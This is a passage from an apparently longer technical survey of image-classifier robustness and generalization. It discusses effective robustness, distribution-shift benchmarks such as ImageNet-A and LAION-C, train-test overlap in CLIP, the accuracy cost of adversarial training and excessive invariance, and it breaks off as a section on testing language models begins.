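Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if it uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if it uses images altered to test robustness. Their synthetic shifts included pixel attacks with PGD and 38 corruptions, such as noise and fog. They also tested three kinds of natural shift.

A dataset shift comes from collecting images of the same classes in a different way. ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's original procedure, is a mild example. ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms, is a stronger one.

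A consistency shift uses neighboring frames from a video. The network classifies one frame, called the anchor, and the frames just before and after it, which look almost the same to people. The researchers count the worst answer, so the network has to classify every frame correctly to be counted as correct.

An adversarially filtered shift comes from choosing images that a particular network gets wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Much of the set's difficulty was therefore specific to the network used to filter it.

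Consistency shifts test robustness, with neighbouring video frames serving as the perturbed images. A neighbouring frame shows the same object a fraction of a second after the anchor frame and keeps the anchor's label, much as a slightly altered seed image keeps the seed's label. Dataset shifts and ImageNet-A test generalization.

### Effective and relative robustness

Networks that do well on ImageNet usually do well on shifted images too, so a high score on shifted images may only reflect high accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard test set, compared with five for the first.

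To judge whether a loss is large, one needs to know how much a typical network of the same accuracy loses. The researchers fit a curve $\beta$ to the results of 78 standard networks, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network $f$ beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

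Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. The curve becomes a straight line if both accuracies are written as log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = w \ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. A typical network that scores 80% on the standard test set would score 68.7% on the shifted one, and a typical network that scores 90% would score 83.2%. The first model in the example has an effective robustness of 75 − 68.7 = 6.3 points, and the second has 76 − 83.2 = −7.2 points.

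Effective robustness can rise while a network gets worse at everything. Relative robustness guards against this by comparing a modified network $f'$ with the original $f$ on the shifted images:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose a developer had produced the 80% model by retraining the 90% model to resist noise. Effective robustness would have risen by 13.5 points, but relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point, because the original model would classify more of the shifted images correctly. A useful change to a network has to score above zero on both measures.

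### Little carried over to natural shifts

Developers had tried to make 86 of the 204 classifiers robust, for example with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Many of these 86 were more robust to synthetic changes than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but on ImageNetV2 nearly all of them were about as accurate as standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). For pixel attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

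Such a correlation is hard to find on ImageNetV2. Even the networks that did best there beat the prediction by only a point or two, and Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the accuracy drop to noise in how its images were chosen, which robust training could not fix. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts. Robustness to some corruptions, such as brightness changes and blur, predicted robustness to dataset shifts better than robustness to others did, but networks trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness to those shifts.

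Extra training data was the main exception. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Quantity alone doesn't explain this, because one network trained on 300 million images had −0.23. Shrinking ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness. The researchers suspect that the diversity or quality of the data matters.

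Adversarial training was an exception on video. On one set of clips, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, meaning their answers held up better from frame to frame than their accuracy on the anchors predicted. That gain isn't surprising, since neighbouring frames differ by small pixel changes, roughly what these networks were trained to resist. But the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, meaning an ordinary ResNet-50 was still right on more of the worst frames.

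### Where corruptions do predict

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion with new test sets. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C's artificial blur and other corruptions also helped on these.

They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. A ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of them correctly. Training it on images distorted by two programs, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised this to 46.8%, a relative robustness of 10.7 points. Taori and colleagues calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination, so it passes both of their tests.

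Adversarial training was less useful on the same images. It narrowed the accuracy gap between ordinary photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because accuracy fell by 17 points on photographs and by almost five on renditions.

The distorted training images helped much less with other shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. A ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of new shopfronts from those countries and 56.7% of French ones. The best of four kinds of distorted training data lowered the French error rate to 55.4%. No method improved results on clothing photographed from other angles or distances by much more than its effect on ordinary accuracy would explain. Learning to tolerate odd textures apparently helps a network with paintings, but it doesn't teach the network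 how shopfronts look in another country.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which corruptions make the best predictors. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one protects a network against another. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of protection into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. From these categories they drew thousands of random benchmarks. For each benchmark, they compared the accuracy 21 networks lost on the corruptions with the accuracy the same networks lost on natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

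| Natural test set | 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 18 corruptions from 6 categories | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Benchmarks predicted accuracy better on every test set when they covered more categories of corruption, and also when they included more corruptions. Giving each category the same number of corruptions helped too. The largest benchmarks were clearly better predictors than ImageNet-C on drawings, renditions and ImageNet-A, but ImageNet-C was better on ImageNetV2.

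All of these correlations are far above the 0.24 from 2020, probably because the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy. A more accurate network usually loses less on both kinds of test, so the results would correlate even if resistance to corruptions had no separate effect. They say the networks they compared have similar accuracy on ordinary images, but those networks range from the small ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a very large outside collection.

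*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a road scene, comparing their scores on artificially corrupted street scenes with their scores on photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. The overall correlation was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and scores under artificial brightness changes had a correlation of 0.27 with scores on real night scenes. Scores on pictures overlaid with frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores on artificial fog did.

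Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions is too strong, given the results for fog and night. A correlation also only helps to rank networks. A carmaker needs to know how often its network fails in snow, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't provide that number without some images of real snow to calibrate it.

The 2020 finding therefore holds in a narrower form. Hendrycks and colleagues showed directly that training against artificial distortions can improve accuracy on new images that differ in sharpness or texture. In general, though, robustness to corruptions still hasn't been shown to add much to what ordinary accuracy predicts, because the studies that found high correlations didn't control for ordinary accuracy.

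### Test sets that are no longer new

Training on web data brought much larger gains on some of these test sets. In Hendrycks and colleagues' study, pretraining on ten times as many labelled ImageNet pictures cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Pretraining a larger network on Instagram images cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram contains many drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's collectors deliberately left out, so that network may already have seen images like those in ImageNet-R during pretraining.

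The same doubt applies to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with class names. Researchers often train it on LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

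They then removed every image from CLIP's training set that was more similar to a test drawing than any ImageNet training image is. These made up 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. A standard ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

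However, removing close matches leaves other drawings in place, and a model can learn about sketches of dogs from sketches of cats. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings. Even after images resembling any of six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the training images, or about 12 million, were renditions. When the researchers trained CLIP on photographs alone, 57 million of them, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. CLIP's accuracy on drawings is real and useful to anyone who needs a program to recognize them, but it would be a mistake to expect equal accuracy on a style that is missing from the web.

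Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show how this distorts effective robustness. The usual calculation predicts accuracy on shifted images from ImageNet accuracy, even for models that never trained on ImageNet. They added a second standard test set, drawn from the other training collection, and predicted from both accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

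$$\ln\frac{\beta(x,y)}{1-\beta(x,y)} = w_x \ln\frac{x}{1-x} + w_y \ln\frac{y}{1-y} + b$$

Across four natural test sets, 14 models trained on LAION images had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only standard, and zero when both standards were used. The fit included those models, which pulls their average towards zero. But Shi and colleagues also downloaded LAION-trained models that they kept out of the fit, and the average for these fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The method requires a sample of each model's training data, so outsiders can't apply it to models whose developers keep that data private.

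Among the older test sets, those made of drawings and renditions no longer present a new style to web-trained models. ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A remain better tests of accuracy on new images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2023 that LAION's images were not noticeably closer to these three sets than ImageNet's were, and that removing close matches changed accuracy on them by little more than a point. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still groups ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A together as out-of-distribution tests for CLIP, which is hard to defend for the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch unless the model's training data excluded drawings.

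### Distortions made to be unfamiliar

Common corruptions have also become less novel to networks trained on web images, since the web is full of blurry and heavily compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dogs and boats, producing about 131,000 test images. To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified, they fine-tuned a large web-trained network on other images with the same distortions. The table gives the network's accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

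| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent line segments replace the whole image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Strips shift sideways and colours separate | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares alternate between light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover the object | 64.4% | 89.8% |
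| Stickers | Patches of other images cover the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The network had scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs. Fine-tuning raised its average accuracy across the six distortions from 57% to 88%, so most of the errors came from the network's unfamiliarity with the distortions rather than from information missing from the images. Li and colleagues caution that the fine-tuned network probably relies on cues that people wouldn't use.

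They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people did much better than the models. This is good evidence that web-trained models have become more robust, not just more familiar with blur.

The hardest images are less informative. The researchers increased each distortion until either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, and an image that people can only guess at isn't a valid input. They also favoured distortions on which current models did poorly, so newer models may improve quickly, as they did on ImageNet-A.

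LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C as a robustness test for web-trained models, but every picture in it is a distorted ImageNet photograph. A network could do well on all six distortions and still misclassify new photographs, such as pictures of French shopfronts.

### Choosing what to photograph again

Corruptions can also help a tester decide which images to use in an expensive physical test. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers, including recent web-trained ones such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and prints under many camera and lighting settings. For each picture that a classifier got right, they averaged the classifier's confidence in the right class over 18 artificial corruptions, then ranked the pictures from lowest to highest average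 confidence.

Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. Ranking pictures by the model's confidence on the clean versions found 58% and 36%, and choosing at random would find about 20%. When the researchers swapped scores between pictures in the same class, the ranking became only slightly better than chance, so the corruptions had provided information about individual pictures, not just about which classes were difficult. For prints in the worst conditions, even the original scores ranked the pictures no better than chance.

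Results were less consistent for predicting the accuracy of whole classifiers. Wei and colleagues started with predictions based on each classifier's average results on clean and corrupted images, then added measures of how its answers and confidence changed from picture to picture. This cut the average prediction error from 3.35 points to 2.25 for prints, but raised it slightly for screens, from 2.88 to 3.00.

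A picture photographed from a screen is still an altered copy, so these results concern robustness and not generalization.

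## Can making a network more robust make it generalize worse?

Adversarial training, the usual defence against pixel attacks, generally makes a network less accurate on ordinary photographs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 for attacks of three sizes.

| Largest change to a pixel | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, ordinary training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
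|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

Protecting the network against the largest attack lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12.6 points. Using unaltered images for half of the training recovered about five of those points but lowered accuracy under attack by four. Ordinary accuracy here means accuracy on new images from the same collection, the mildest kind of generalization. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable or results from too little data and imperfect training methods.

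### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss can be unavoidable, using an invented task with two classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches it with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features each lean slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \ldots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

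Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 away from the true label. The shift is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, but it moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The sign of the average then matches the true label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

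| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No cleverer classifier can escape this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is right on at least a share $1-\delta$ of unaltered inputs, and the attacker can shift each feature by $2\eta$ or more, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

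With $p = 0.95$, the limit on accuracy under attack is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can score at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can score at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier using only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof relies on the attack making the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. Let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and $v$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its ordinary error rate is $pu + (1-p)v$, which is at most $\delta$. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives the true label only where it would have misread that other input, which happens at rate $v$. By the same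 reasoning, it is right at rate $u$ when the strong feature is wrong. Since $p$ is at least one half,

$$pv + (1-p)u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)v + pu\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The bound holds for every classifier, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution, so more training data can't remove the trade-off in this task.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

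### Are real classes far enough apart?

The trade-off in the invented task depends on the two classes overlapping. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes of real images overlap. In each of four collections, they looked for the two closest images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference at any single pixel. The table leaves out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, which they found in two of the collections.

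| Collection | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack limit $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset with broader classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All of these distances are more than twice the attack limit. If any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class stays correct when an input is altered by less than $r$, because the altered input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and results from current training methods.

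Their theorem, however, covers every input that could occur, whereas they measured only the images in each collection. They acknowledge this but still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on these test sets. The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because samples from the invented task would also be well separated, even though that task has a provable trade-off. Among 60,000 inputs drawn from it, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, and the test requires only 0.12. This is because, with 10,000 features, two inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them.

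Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) make a better argument in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They point out that attack limits are meant to keep changes imperceptible, so people can still classify the altered images and are already both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust network could match human accuracy and still score below an ordinary one.

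### Too little data

In practice, adversarially trained networks do very well on their training images. One that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images, so much of its robustness didn't carry over to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

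Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes a network when its output changes under attack. On images of house numbers, adding dropout raised accuracy on unaltered images from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% on unaltered images, so a gap of 2.6 points remained. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and adding dropout to plain adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

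Correctly labelled extra examples can make a network less accurate. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) show how this happens when the correct function is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the right answer is the number itself. A few inputs are slightly off, such as 3.1, for which the right answer is still 3. Ordinary training on 40 examples finds a straight line, which works for almost every input. Robust training has to flatten the line around each example, and the resulting steps fit badly at whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, which include all the whole numbers, robust training has the lower error.

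The 2020 paper analyses the same effect in linear regression, and a small case based on its example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the true rule is $y = 4x_1 + 4x_3$, and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with the answer 4. Many rules fit, and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights, $y = 4x_3$. Now add the altered copy (1, 1, 0), whose right answer is also 4. The smallest weights that fit both examples give

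$$y = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3$$

The weight on $x_1$ has improved from 0 to 2, but the weight on $x_2$, which was correctly 0, is now wrong. If the two features are independent with mean zero and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the mean squared error changes from $16\lambda_1$ to $4\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$. With variances of 1 and 9, it rises from 16 to 40. More examples that fixed the weight on $x_2$ would remove the problem.

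Experimental results conflict on whether adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy more or less as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that it helped ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but hurt it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank with more images. They also found that adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST, and attributed the difference from the earlier result to the network's starting weights. Both trends could be real. The 2020 paper mentions a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the drop first grows with more data and then disappears.

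### Adding images without labels

If a shortage of data is the problem, unlabelled images can help, since they are much cheaper than labelled ones. In robust self-training, an ordinary network learns from the labelled images and then labels the unlabelled ones. A second network undergoes adversarial training on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method doesn't increase error on ordinary inputs. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images.

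| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacked images (up to 8/255 per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved both scores for adversarial training. They also helped ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between 96.4% for ordinary training and 91.8% for adversarial training, both with the extra images. The images narrowed the gap from 7.9 points to 4.6.

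How much accuracy a network loses on unaltered images also depends on the kind of change it is trained to withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network against rotations and shifts, its accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% on unaltered images and from 0.2% to 73.9% on the worst rotated or shifted version of each image. Stutz and colleagues also lowered ordinary error by training with on-manifold examples. The trade-off is mainly a problem when networks are trained against worst-case pixel changes.

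### How large the cost is now

Papers on robust training often report a network's ordinary accuracy without saying what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers. Published figures for exactly the same type of network were available for 90 of them.

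| Images and attack limit | Networks with an exact match | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 points | gain of 0.4 to loss of 20.5 |

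Bunzel emphasizes larger gaps, of up to 29.5 points on average, from comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network of any design. Those gaps include differences in design as well as the loss caused by robustness. The matched figures could still be too low, because Bunzel used older published scores for some ImageNet networks even though better training recipes exist.

The averages cover networks from 2018 to 2024. Robust ImageNet networks from 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, partly because designs improved. The most robust ImageNet network in the collection scored 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.1% under attack.

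Small further gains in robustness can come with larger losses in ordinary accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares recent training methods on a small CIFAR-10 network. It reports that when one method used a stronger attack late in training, accuracy under attack rose from 50.7% to 51.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.8%. Papers from 2026 still treat the trade-off as unsolved. *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to raise both scores together instead of finding a better compromise, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the trade-off "hard to handle".

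### When the answer should have changed

All these results assume that the altered images keep their labels. If an alteration does change the label, a network that keeps its old answer is wrong. Researchers call this fault excessive invariance. In the notation used earlier, where $h$ is the network's answer and $c$ the true label, the two opposite faults are

$$\text{too sensitive: } h(x') \ne h(x),\; c(x') = c(x) \qquad \text{too invariant: } h(x') = h(x),\; c(x') \ne c(x)$$

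Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018) found the second fault in networks trained in the ordinary way. They built a network that can run backwards, turning its outputs back into an image. Only some of those outputs are class scores. When they combined the class scores from one picture with the remaining outputs from another, the resulting image looked like the second picture but received exactly the first picture's scores. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, where the network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18. A gradient-based search found the same fault in an ordinary ResNet-152. They attribute the fault to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using more features than it needs to classify its training images.

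Robust training can make this fault worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts from the extreme case of a network that gives the same answer to everything. A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black if its value is below 0.5 and white if it is above. Most small changes don't affect it, but a grey stroke just below 0.5 disappears, so a 4 with one faint stroke could look like a 1.

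A classifier can wrongly change its answer when the true class stays the same, or wrongly keep its answer when the true class changes, and a search for one fault can miss the other. In one experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues used two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, but it ignores ten of the dimensions. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points. Attacks that try to change its answer succeed only on the outer sphere, where moving some of a point's length into the ignored dimensions makes the point seem closer to the centre to the classifier. Attacks that change the true class while keeping the answer succeed only on the inner sphere, where adding length in the ignored dimensions moves a point to the outer sphere.

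### A robustness test that rewards the wrong answer

A one-dimensional example shows how a robustness test can favour the worse network. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, and the true class changes from A to B at 5. The available data cover only 0 to 4.6 and 6.7 to 10. The robustness test changes each input by up to 1. One network correctly switches its answer at 5, and another switches at 5.65.

| Test | Network that switches at 5 | Network that switches at 5.65 |
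|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the available data | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, changes of up to 1 | 92.4% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 100% | 93.5% |

For the seed 4.6, a network passes the test only if it answers A for everything from 3.6 to 5.6. The first network fails because it correctly answers B from 5 upwards. The second network passes because it keeps answering A up to 5.65. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the second network's mistake because the data contain nothing between 4.6 and 6.7.

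*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) suggests that something similar happens with MNIST, whose digits are all centred and cleaned up. The dataset has few images near the true class boundaries, so a network can learn to tolerate changes that are too large.

Lowering the limit only partly solves the problem, because two changes with the same pixel distance can differ in whether they alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added barely visible random noise to another copy, at the same straight-line distance from the original. A network that tolerates every change of that size must give the pineapple the goldfinch's label, while one that doesn't may change its label because of the noise. They also prove that constructing a distance measure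 without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task. Limits based on human tolerance, such as those of Hu and colleagues, reduce the risk but don't remove it.

### Asking people about the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust networks have this fault by altering MNIST test digits so that people would read them differently. For each test digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the test digit look more like it, within a set limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

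| Allowed change | Made by | Share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, by any amount (about 26 on average when successful) | Program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 at every pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 at every pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 at every pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 at every pixel | Hand | 88% |

These limits were common in research on MNIST and are well below 0.737, the distance Yang and colleagues measured between the closest images of different classes. But that distance applies to the images in MNIST, and people can recognize many other digits that fall between them. The human study provides no evidence that labels change at the limit of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used.

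Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label for 96 of the program's 100 images at that limit, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited digits. A network that never changed its answer would have scored about the same, since people gave new labels to 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it depends on the original labels still being correct after the images are changed.

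Other robust networks had the same problem. On the images at the 0.3 limit that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the same label as people 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. There were few images, but agreement also fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger changes. Rotating and shifting the training images helped somewhat, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

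This study collected human labels only for MNIST, because no other image collection had networks robust to such large changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that labels can change at 25/255 and 32/255. The experiment therefore doesn't show that current robust networks for photographs are too invariant at their usual limits. Photographs of small objects may be an exception, since changing a few pixels can cover the whole object.

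### Choosing a network by one score

A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy, or only at accuracy under attack, will choose different networks. Among the three CIFAR-10 networks that Raghunathan and colleagues trained with unlabelled images, ordinary training wins on unaltered images and TRADES wins on attacked ones. The better choice depends on the share $q$ of inputs that an attacker alters:

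$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1-q) \times \text{accuracy on unaltered inputs} + q \times \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The network with ordinary training gets the most answers right if $q$ is below about 7%. Between about 7% and 31%, plain adversarial training is best, although it doesn't have the highest accuracy on either test. Above about 31%, TRADES is best. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If a single successful attack could cause a crash or a theft, a developer may accept lower ordinary accuracy even when attacks are rare.

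Neither score reveals excessive invariance, so a developer who trains a network to resist large changes should also test it on altered images whose correct label has changed. People have to label these images, but the test can be small. Fifty hand-edited digits were enough to reveal this flaw in the network with the 87% guarantee.

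## How are language models tested for each goal?

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it answers a question by making these predictions one after another. To test its robustness, a tester rewords, reformats or misspells a prompt and checks whether the answer stays equivalent. To test generalization, the tester sets problems the model can't have seen in training. Both tests are harder with text than with pictures. A picture of a 3 still looks like a 3 after a little noise is added, but changing one short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Unseen problems are hard to find because a large model's training data may include much of the public web, including the tests.

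### Three kinds of test for text

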